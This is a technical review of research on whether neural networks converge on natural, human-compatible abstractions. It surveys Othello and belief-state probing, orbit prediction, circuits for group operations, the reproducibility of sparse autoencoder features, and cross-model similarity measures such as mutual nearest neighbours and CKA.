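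The networks were apparently grouping boards by their legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the full board, the networks often got the board wrong but still produced one with exactly the right set of legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers an explanation based on how the networks are trained. Training to predict the next move directly favours only features that help predict that move. Other features of the board survive because they help with later predictions, or because the network uses the same machinery at many positions in the game.

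These findings are consistent with the intervention results. A network can represent the whole board and use it, while a little further training still makes it rely on the set of legal moves because that is easier to learn. But the findings show that finding a variable inside a network doesn't establish that it is the network's main way of dividing up the world.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

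In Othello the moves reveal the board completely, but in most worlds the observations leave some doubt about the current state, so a good predictor has to keep track of probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied this case with hidden Markov models, which jump at random between a few hidden states and emit a symbol with each jump.

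One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching midway doesn't know where in the cycle the process is. Two 1s in a row settle it, because they can only be the fixed 1 followed by a random 1, and the next symbol must be 0. Before that, the best the observer can do is to hold a belief η, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. After each symbol x, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

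η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another.

For a process with three hidden states, every belief about the current state is a point in a triangle. In the main experiment, the possible beliefs form a fractal in that triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional activations. They found a plane containing the same fractal. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression's predictions all fell in the middle of the triangle, which shows that the regression alone did not create the fractal.

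A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later ones. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the true distances well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched differences in next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that matter only for later symbols. This is a better result than the one for Othello, though the world is far smaller and the distinctions affect predictions within a few steps.

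*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network uses these beliefs, which Shai and colleagues did not check. It used two hidden processes that each took the other's output as input. Linear probes recovered the network's beliefs about both almost perfectly, with R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence and left the other belief unchanged, the network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new combination. This is some of the best evidence that a network can learn a designer's variables and use them separately, although the edits did not work for every process tested.

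### How networks arrange what they learn

Whether a network stores hidden variables separately or only in mixtures bears on whether its abstractions are discrete. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into one of 432 symbols, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. Tracking every joint combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take two per process, or 10 in all. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, and the dimensions for different processes were nearly at right angles.

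The researchers then replaced a fraction of the symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become entangled, and tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded into more dimensions to recover the lost information. This suggests that transformers tend to divide the world into parts even when doing so somewhat reduces their accuracy. The results for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a running memory, were only partly similar. All five processes could be read linearly from their activity, but the larger networks spread that activity over more dimensions.

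The result supports discreteness only between processes. Within the two dimensions for one process, no pair of axes stands out, so a mixture of two quantities from the same part of the world could serve as well as either quantity alone.

An observer who sees less of a system can also need more dimensions to track it. In another experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, an observer who sees the outputs of two interacting processes needs 8 dimensions to track them, while an observer who sees only one output needs about 22, because the hidden output makes the beliefs about the two processes depend on each other. The trained networks followed the same pattern, averaging 16 dimensions with the full view and 27 with the partial one. How well a system can be abstracted may therefore depend on which variables a mind can observe, as well as on the system itself.

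Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, show how a transformer can compute the variables it needs to predict a simulated walk. The walker must reach a target on a grid on exactly the twentieth step and otherwise moves at random. Its position and the time are enough to predict the rest of the walk. The transformer computes both in its first layer. It gives each move a code, with opposite codes for left and right and for up and down, and averages the codes of all the moves so far. The average depends only on the walker's mean displacement per step, x/t and y/t. A separate part of the activations encodes the time t.

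Obstacles made three positions on the grid share the same next-step probabilities, but the transformer still represented them differently. It also used nearly the same coordinates when the researchers changed the targets or added obstacles. Sixty recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well, and linear probes could read position and time from them too. To see what else the activations contained, the researchers reversed the regression and predicted the activations from the coordinates. In the transformers, the three coordinates explained 86 to 99% of the variation at that early stage. In the recurrent networks they explained much less, because the activations also contained other information.

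A linear probe can make two networks look more alike than they are, because it finds the combination of activations that best matches the target and ignores everything else. In this simulated world, the two designs both contained the information needed for prediction but arranged it differently. The theory of natural latents predicts only that the information is shared.

How a network arranges its representations can also depend on what it is trained to output. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied whether the difference between a square and a circle has the same direction inside a network when both are red as when both are blue. Their score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so 1 means that shape and colour are cleanly separate. In a deep image network trained on 3dshapes, the set of computer-generated rooms that Kleinman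 and colleagues also used, the score did not rise steadily during training and levelled off well below 1.

For a simplified linear network, they solved the training process exactly. The final score is

(1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

where ν compares the strength of patterns that depend on particular combinations of shape and colour with the strength of the pattern for shape alone. One ν describes the inputs and the other the training targets. If both are 0.25, the score is 0.6. Greater depth raises the score, and the size of the initial weights controls the highest value it reaches during training. If the targets are simply labels for shape and colour, ν_out is zero and the final score is 1 whatever the images look like. A network trained on human labels may therefore separate human concepts because of the labels rather than the world, which is a good reason to prefer experiments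 where the network only predicts its observations.

### Good predictions without the designer's variables

The most striking negative result comes from simulated solar systems. Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million sequences, each recording the positions of planets and their sun at regular intervals. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999) and generated long orbits accurately.

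To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, they then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. When they supplied 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, all nonsense. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and did not depend on distance. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law on every sample.

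The transformer could evidently predict orbits without a usable version of the law that produced them. Vafa and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, but only after building Newton's laws of motion into its design. Their result shows that the data contain enough information to recover the law, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a network without those built-in laws would find it.

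Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in a much simpler world, where a marker moves left or right, or stays put, on a line of up to five positions. Every type of network they tried learned to predict legal moves all of the time, but scores on the test used for Othello fell as the line got longer. On five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike however the marker reached it, compared with 0.78 for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The transformer's design seems to have been part of the problem, since the marker's position is a very simple hidden variable.

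Kvinge and colleagues looked for more abstract structure. Their networks learned the operation of a *group*, such as addition on a clock face with 100 hours, where 70 + 50 = 20. They tested the networks for three ideas from algebra.

- Commutativity means that a + b = b + a. The networks showed some signs of it. For a number they had never met in training, their answers for the two orders agreed more often than chance, even though the answers were mostly wrong.

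- The identity is the element that changes nothing, like 0 in addition. The networks were no better at adding 0 than at anything else, and the researchers found no sign that they treated it as special.

- A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, like the even hours on the clock. Linear probes detected subgroups more reliably than random sets of the same size, but only in some training runs.

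Kvinge and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to learn a property that simplifies many cases. Commutativity applies to every sum, while the rule for 0 covers only 199 of the 10,000 possible sums on this clock. One of the tests for the identity was also very hard to pass, because it required a network to add 0 to a number that had never appeared in its inputs. Unless a network uses the same codes for inputs and outputs, training provides no evidence that the new input symbol and the matching output symbol stand for the same number.

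### Are the designer's variables the natural ones?

All these experiments check whether the network represents variables that a person chose. If it doesn't, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the designer may have chosen variables that no sensible learner would use. Even when it does, the designer may have given the simulated world a convenient structure that real environments lack.

A simulated world can always be described in ways other than its designer's. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same data, as Shai and colleagues note, so the data give no reason to favour the one the designer wrote down. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any pair of interleaved sequences can be described as two agents reacting to each other, even if the designer intended no agents. They leave open which of several possible divisions a network will learn.

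There is some evidence that networks learn the smallest description. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) used processes that no conventional model with a finite number of hidden states can describe exactly. One of them can be described exactly with the mathematics of a single quantum bit, although the data are ordinary symbols and the networks ran on ordinary computers. Transformers and three kinds of recurrent network all learned the compact description. The angles between belief states matched it with R² between 0.99 and 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for a conventional approximation. The result supports convergence but not human-compatibility, because these variables would be unfamiliar to humans. The networks' agreement is also less surprising because they all trained on data from the same process.

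The designer's choice can be checked against the conditions for a natural latent before any network is trained. In the belief experiments, the past symbols can be treated as one part and the future symbols as the other. The belief mediates between them because it contains all the information in the past symbols that bears on the future ones. The past symbols also determine the belief, but the future symbols generally do not, so the redundancy condition fails for the future symbols. Similarly, the moves so far in an Othello game determine the board exactly, but the remaining moves give only partial information about it.

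These variables are therefore not natural latents under the obvious division into past and future. Networks still converge on them, because anyone who predicts the whole future optimally from the same past has to keep the same distinctions. This convergence is weaker than the hypothesis needs, since it covers learners who have seen the same things, whereas people learn about dogs from different dogs.

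For the orbits, the conditions favour Kepler's variables over Newton's. An early stretch of a planet's orbit and a late one each reveal the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse and the orbital period, and these account for most of what the two stretches share. Neither stretch reveals the planet's mass, because a light planet follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass. In principle, the mass could be estimated from the planet's pull on its sun, but Jupiter moves our Sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units (AU), and the network received positions rounded to steps of about 0.014 AU. The mass therefore fails the redundancy condition, and the force on the planet depends on the mass.

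This could explain part of the network's failure, since the experiment tested the network on a quantity that the orbits barely determine and compared it with a model that received the masses directly. It doesn't explain all of the failure, because the inverse-square dependence on distance is the same in every solar system and can be worked out from a single elliptical orbit. That makes it a very good candidate for something many minds should learn. A fairer test would have the network predict each planet's acceleration, which does not depend on the planet's own mass, and would also look for the size and shape of the ellipse.

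This also changes how to interpret the group experiments. Suppose the designer shuffles the names of the elements and takes two large random samples of the addition table as the parts. Either sample is nearly enough to work out the whole table, and given the table, the samples have nothing else in common, so the whole table is the natural latent. The identity is redundant, because a single sum of the form a + b = a reveals it, but it mediates badly, because it leaves most of the table unexplained. The theory therefore predicts that a good learner will contain enough information to pick out the identity, but not that it will represent the identity separately. Failing to find a separate representation is no evidence against natural latents, although it counts slightly against human-compatibility, because mathematicians find the concept of an identity indispensable.

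The conditions can't always distinguish between two choices of variables. "Mine and yours" and "black and white" are relabellings of each other once you know whose turn it is, so either both meet the conditions or neither does. Only looking inside the network showed which one it used.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment with trained networks in a world built to contain a known natural latent, although Wentworth and Lorell have suggested the idea. A simple version could generate each sequence from one of two hidden processes, chosen at random at the start and never changed. A long enough stretch from either end would reveal the process, and two stretches separated by a gap would share almost no other information. The designer could add variables that are just as useful for prediction but affect only one stretch, and then train different networks on different parts of the sequences.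 If the networks stored the shared variable no more consistently than the others, and editing its representation worked no better, convergence would have failed under the conditions that should favor it most according to the theory.

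## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features

Nobody has a list of the variables that networks trained on photographs or ordinary text ought to learn, but experimenters can compare the networks with each other. The simplest design uses two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Agreement between such similar networks is only weak evidence for convergence, but disagreement would undermine the natural abstraction hypothesis, because if even these networks don't learn the same features, there is little reason to expect people and machines to.

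### Neurons in image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early comparison of separately trained networks, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier on the same photographs. Each was right about 59% of the time. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 12 in one network need not correspond to neuron 12 in another. Li and colleagues therefore recorded every neuron's activation on a large set of images and paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations were most strongly correlated with its own.

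In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. This is a lot of disagreement, especially for a lenient threshold. At a correlation of 0.5, one neuron accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

Some of the mismatch may come from matching neurons one to one. One network might use six neurons to represent the varieties of human face and another might use five, which leaves one neuron without a partner even though both networks have the same information. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that kept most of the weights near zero. An average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second was enough to predict each neuron without losing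 much accuracy. They concluded that small groups of neurons in the two networks cover the same subspace but divide it along different axes. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things or the method had failed.

### Circuits for group operations

In small networks trained on exact tasks, researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm and compare that. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine elements of a group, as in the clock-face addition that Kvinge and colleagues used. On a clock with 113 hours, a trained network turns each number a into a rotation by the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k. Performing one rotation after another adds their angles. The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional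 to

2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is highest when c is correct. It can use several values of k at once and add up the scores.

These rotations are an example of a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. Every finite group has a fixed list of basic representations. Chughtai and colleagues found the same algorithm in networks of two architectures trained on seven groups, but which representations a network learned depended on the random seed. They trained 50 networks on the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which has six basic representations apart from a trivial one. The networks most often learned the same two, but some learned different ones or a larger number, and the order also varied. The networks even tended to learn one representation over another of the same size that would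 have performed better for the same total weight.

Chughtai and colleagues see this as evidence for weak universality, meaning that all the networks follow common principles, and against strong universality, meaning that they all learn the same features and circuits. They suggest that real tasks might have a "periodic table" of features, with each network learning some of them. That would fit the claim that most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions.

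The variation between networks is stronger evidence against convergence for some groups than for others. In addition modulo 113, any value of k can be turned into any other by relabelling the numbers in a way that preserves addition, because 113 is prime. The task therefore favours no particular value, and networks that use different values have learned equivalent solutions. For the group of rearrangements of five objects, the representations differ in size and in which rearrangements they distinguish, so variation there is better evidence that the features a network learns are arbitrary.

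Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on clock addition could learn entirely different circuits, which looked like a counterexample to universality. Two later papers dispute this. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that all the architectures it studies represent the numbers with the same class of geometric shapes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a single abstract algorithm that covers the earlier accounts and also fits circuits from networks that rearrange lists. More abstract descriptions make similarities easier to find, since any two networks that add correctly at least give the same answers. But this algorithm also leads to testable predictions about a network's internals. For example, it predicts that on a clock with n hours, a network needs on the order of log n features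 to separate right answers clearly from wrong ones, and tests across architectures confirmed this.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so recent comparisons mostly use sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a long list. If h is the list of activations at some point in the language model, the autoencoder computes

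z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z gives the strength of each feature, ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while limiting how many features are active. A common type, TopK, keeps only the k strongest features. An older type penalizes the total strength of the active features. In both, each feature's direction in activation space is a column of W_dec.

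To compare two autoencoders trained on the same network, researchers usually measure the cosine of the angle between feature directions and count a match at 0.7 or above. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a match is almost never due to chance. The threshold is still fairly loose, because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

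Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired features one to one and counted a pair as a match if the encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features matched in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B. Both Pythia autoencoders had a feature for adverbs of frequency such as "often". But a feature in one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations was paired with a feature in the other for characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. When they compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

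Each comparison involved only one language model, so these figures show how much two runs of the tool can differ on the same network. They don't directly measure whether different networks learn the same features. If a comparison between two networks found 30% of features in common, the mismatch might therefore come entirely from the tool.

### Why the autoencoders disagree

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same subspace from run to run, as Li and colleagues had found for neurons.

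Gerasimov and colleagues simulated one possible cause of unstable features. They made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The autoencoders found the plane but not a consistent set of directions within it. This does not prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has the same cause.

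With more training, the share of unstable features in GPT-2 fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Its penalty can favour one set of axes over another that reconstructs the activations equally well, so some of its consistency may come from the penalty rather than from the network.

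Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked autoencoder features by how much the language model's predictions worsened when each was removed. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another training run of the autoencoder, compared with an expected 19 to 27 in a random 50. They traced this to a few enormous activations, which put most of the variation in a layer along a single direction. A TopK autoencoder can build that direction from one feature or from many partly aligned ones whose other components cancel out, and each run found a different combination.

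When Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training, the share of the top 50 features that matched rose to between 73 and 99.5% in the affected models. Much of the apparent disagreement about important features therefore came from this direction. Across all features, however, the share that matched was still only 44 to 68%.

The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. As the smaller runs were given more data, their reconstruction of the activations nearly matched that of the larger runs well before their features did. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead varied the number of features and the choice of texts, using two embedding models, which turn a whole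 text into one list of numbers.

The table collects the results. Every comparison is within a single network and uses a cosine threshold of 0.7.

| Source | What differed between autoencoders | Directions compared | Share of features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Random seed | Encoder and decoder | 42% (Pythia 160M), 30% (Llama 3 8B) |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Random seed | Decoder | About 75% on average (GPT-2) |
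| Delisle and Tan | Random seed | Decoder | 44–68% (ten models) |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Training data: 5 or 50 million tokens, against 500 million | Encoder and decoder | 2% rising to 29% (a TopK variant), 28% rising to 47% (older type), both in Gemma 2 2B |
| Peng and colleagues | Number of features: 4,096 against every larger size up to 131,072 | Decoder | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Training texts | Decoder | 26–59% |

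The rate at which features recur varies too widely for any single figure to represent it. It depends on the language model, the type and size of autoencoder, the amount of training, and whether encoder directions must also match.

A high share of matches could also come from features that have nothing to do with the world. An autoencoder trained on the activations of a network with random weights will still find features that an automated method can describe convincingly. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this possibility by repeating their experiment on an untrained GPT-2. The share of stable features fell sharply, so the stability in the trained network reflects something it learned.

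### Features in different language models

Cosine similarity can't be used to compare features from two different networks, because each network has its own axes. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two language models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activation correlated with it most. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, pairs whose strongest examples had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

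That figure is not comparable with the shares in the table, because Lan and colleagues set no minimum correlation. They mainly wanted to know whether the remaining features that were close together in one model were also close together in the other. One measure of this similarity was 0.70 for middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. Groups of features for emotions or the calendar also matched well across models, but in one pair of Gemma models the features for countries did not score clearly above chance.

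This is decent evidence that different language models share some features and relate them in similar ways. But the filter selected pairs that respond to the same words, which favours agreement, and most of the models came from the same families. A cleaner test would train several autoencoders on each of several networks, then compare how much the features overlap between networks with how much they overlap between autoencoders trained on the same network. If the two overlaps were about equal, the networks would agree as closely as autoencoders can measure.

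### Complexity and the order of learning

Two networks can also look different internally when they have learned to do the same thing. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new data.

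Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly the network represented each feature by calculating how much of the variation in its activations they could predict from that feature alone. The easy feature accounted for far more than the hard one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, particularly while the network was learning the hard one. On a plot of the two main directions of variation, the activations formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. Someone looking only at this plot would probably conclude that the network had never learned the hard feature.

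Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can compute a hard feature through many different sequences of steps, so Lampinen and colleagues then counted all the variation that depended on the four relevant inputs. The gap disappeared when they used this measure and trained the hard feature first. Networks also tended to represent a feature more strongly if it was common in the training data, and transformers favoured features they had to output earlier. These patterns appeared across many architectures and tasks, although some combinations reversed them.

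The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which information minds keep, so a difference in how strongly two networks represent a feature is not by itself evidence against it. But the difference can distort comparisons, because an autoencoder is trained to reduce its total reconstruction error and is more likely to miss a weakly represented feature, which contributes little to that error. Two networks that learned the same features in a different order might then appear to have different features.

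The features that networks seem to share may be the ones that are easiest to detect. The results for frequency roughly fit this explanation. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, and Peng and colleagues also found that common features were more likely to persist. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that natural abstractions ought to be simple and common anyway, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

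### Partial overlap and discreteness

Partial overlap between the features of separately trained networks could mean that abstractions form a discrete set from which each run recovers only some, or a continuum from which each run picks arbitrary points. *Natural Abstractions* mentions a worry from Charlie Steiner, related to the second possibility, that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful in alignment.

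The distribution of matches gives some support to the idea that features form a discrete set. Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups of features, one with a close counterpart and one with nothing similar, whereas features spread along a continuum would produce many near misses. In GPT-2, too, most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features, however, are evidence against a discrete set. If only the subspace they span recurs, any set of axes within it may be as good as another, which is the same problem as with the mixture aω + bT.

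Peng and colleagues argue that many features should be discrete. They assume that a network builds each embedding from at most K of M features. If the inputs are varied enough and the feature directions are sufficiently distinct, no other set of M features can describe every embedding exactly using at most K at a time. A smaller set would need at least 2K features for some embeddings.

They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more economical. The theory predicts that even small autoencoders will recover the most common features and that larger ones will keep them. About 70% of features persisted across sizes, which fits this prediction well. The overlap between autoencoders trained on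 different texts is less impressive, but it is much higher than for principal component analysis, a standard method without the sparsity requirement, where at most 15% of directions matched.

The argument works only if features are absent most of the time and sometimes appear separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can't reliably separate two features that always occur together unless it makes further assumptions. Trees and sidewalks are often absent and can appear separately, but a gear always has both a speed and a temperature. Sparsity may therefore explain why minds would learn discrete objects and topics, but not why they would represent speed and temperature rather than mixtures of the two. The theorem also doesn't apply to the 20 features that Gerasimov and colleagues put in one plane, in this case because the features' directions are too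 close together.

Even if one network has a discrete set of features, another network may have a different set. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared pairs of transcoders trained with different seeds on a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. In most configurations, more than half of the features that recurred in both transcoders with a cosine above 0.7 were single neurons of the original network, and larger transcoders found few additional stable features. A layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neurons provide a discrete set of directions whatever the network has learned. Many of the features that transcoders find most reliably may therefore be specific to one network. In the deeper layers of Li and colleagues' image classifiers,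 most neurons had no close counterpart even in a network trained on the same photographs.

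## Representational similarity across modalities, scales and scientific domains

The results of matching features one by one depend heavily on the tool that extracts the features. Another approach compares how two networks arrange the same inputs, without matching individual features. If both networks place photographs of dogs close together and far from photographs of bridges, they are similar in that respect, even if their individual neurons behave differently. Researchers can also compare a vision model with a language model this way, by giving one a photograph and the other its caption.

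Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued on this basis that networks trained on different data, for different tasks and in different modalities (kinds of input, such as images and text) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with photographs and sentences as shadows of the same world, which a learner with enough of either should recover. They expect larger models to converge more because fewer representations suit a network that must do many tasks, a bigger network is more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

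### How it differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis

The Platonic hypothesis is the best-known relative of the convergence claim, but it is about the geometry of whole representations. A network turns each input x into a list of numbers f(x), called an embedding. Huh and colleagues describe a network by its *kernel*, the table of similarities between every pair of inputs:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

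They predict that these tables will become more alike. The natural abstraction hypothesis does not require this, because two networks can keep the same information and have very different kernels. Suppose two networks store a gear's speed and temperature, but one multiplies speed by ten and the other multiplies temperature by ten. Gears of similar speed will be close together in the first network, and gears of similar temperature in the second.

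Two networks can also get a perfect similarity score while storing different variables. Suppose one stores speed and temperature, and the other stores their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The second representation is a rotation of the first, so all the distances are identical, even though the second network stores only mixtures of speed and temperature. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence against natural abstractions, and even a perfect score doesn't show whether the abstractions are discrete.

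Huh and colleagues support their prediction with an argument about an idealised world made of discrete events. They consider a learner that has to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, its kernel approaches

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. If every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images as for sentences, so a vision learner and a language learner end up with the same kernel. They found a real case that roughly fits. Co-occurrence in images and co-occurrence in text gave similar arrangements of colours, close to the way people perceive them.

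Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one assumption is the weak point. "A dog on a beach" describes many different photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech." They suggest that when inputs contain different information, the amount of shared information limits how similar the representations can become.

### Two ways to score similarity

Their main measure is the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. For each input i, the experimenter finds the k most similar other inputs according to network A and according to network B, then averages the overlap:

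score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)| / k

Here n is the number of inputs and Nₖᴬ(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in network A. The table gives a made-up example with five captioned photographs. Each cell lists the two nearest neighbours, closest first.

| Item | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf |
| Wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf |
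| Taxi | bus, cat | bus, wolf |
| Bus | taxi, cat | taxi, wolf |

With k = 1, the models agree only about the taxi and the bus, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4. With k = 2, they agree completely about the three animals and half agree about the two vehicles, which gives (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/5 = 0.8. Both models separate animals from vehicles, but they disagree about which animals are most alike, and the larger k hides that disagreement. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average by chance, which is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2.

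*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the entire similarity tables. The experimenter first adjusts each network's table so that every row and column averages zero, then calculates the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

K and L are the adjusted tables, and the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if a rotation, a shift and a uniform rescaling turn one representation into the other. Unlike the neighbour score, CKA depends on how similar each pair is, including pairs that are far apart.

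### The scores from 2024

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of other visual tasks had more similar representations than weak models did.

To compare models across modalities, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions and set k to 10. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, and longer, more detailed captions also raised the score. The highest score was 0.16, compared with a maximum of 1 and about 0.01 expected by chance. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the difference still unexplained.

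The vision and language models could reach a score of 0.16 by agreeing only on sixteen broad topics. Suppose both sort the 1,024 items into the same 16 equal categories and choose each item's ten neighbours at random from its category. Each item then has 63 candidates, so each of the vision model's picks has a 10/63 chance of also being among the language model's ten, which gives an expected score of 0.16. The real models may agree in a less tidy way.

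### How width and depth inflate a score

The Platonic hypothesis depends mostly on the trend that similarity rises as models improve. Larger models usually have longer embeddings and more layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that both can raise similarity scores even when two networks have nothing in common.

Width affects CKA because the cosine between unrelated tables is rarely zero when the embeddings have many dimensions and there are few inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the average score after random re-pairing. For pure noise with d dimensions and n inputs, this average is about d/(n + d), so two noise representations with 1,024 dimensions would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. Real embeddings vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still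 tends to rise with width. Adding inputs lowers it. The neighbour score's chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they usually try every pair and report the best score. This gives deeper models more chances of a lucky match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired the images with the wrong captions many times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They then took a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time and rescaled the real score s:

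calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

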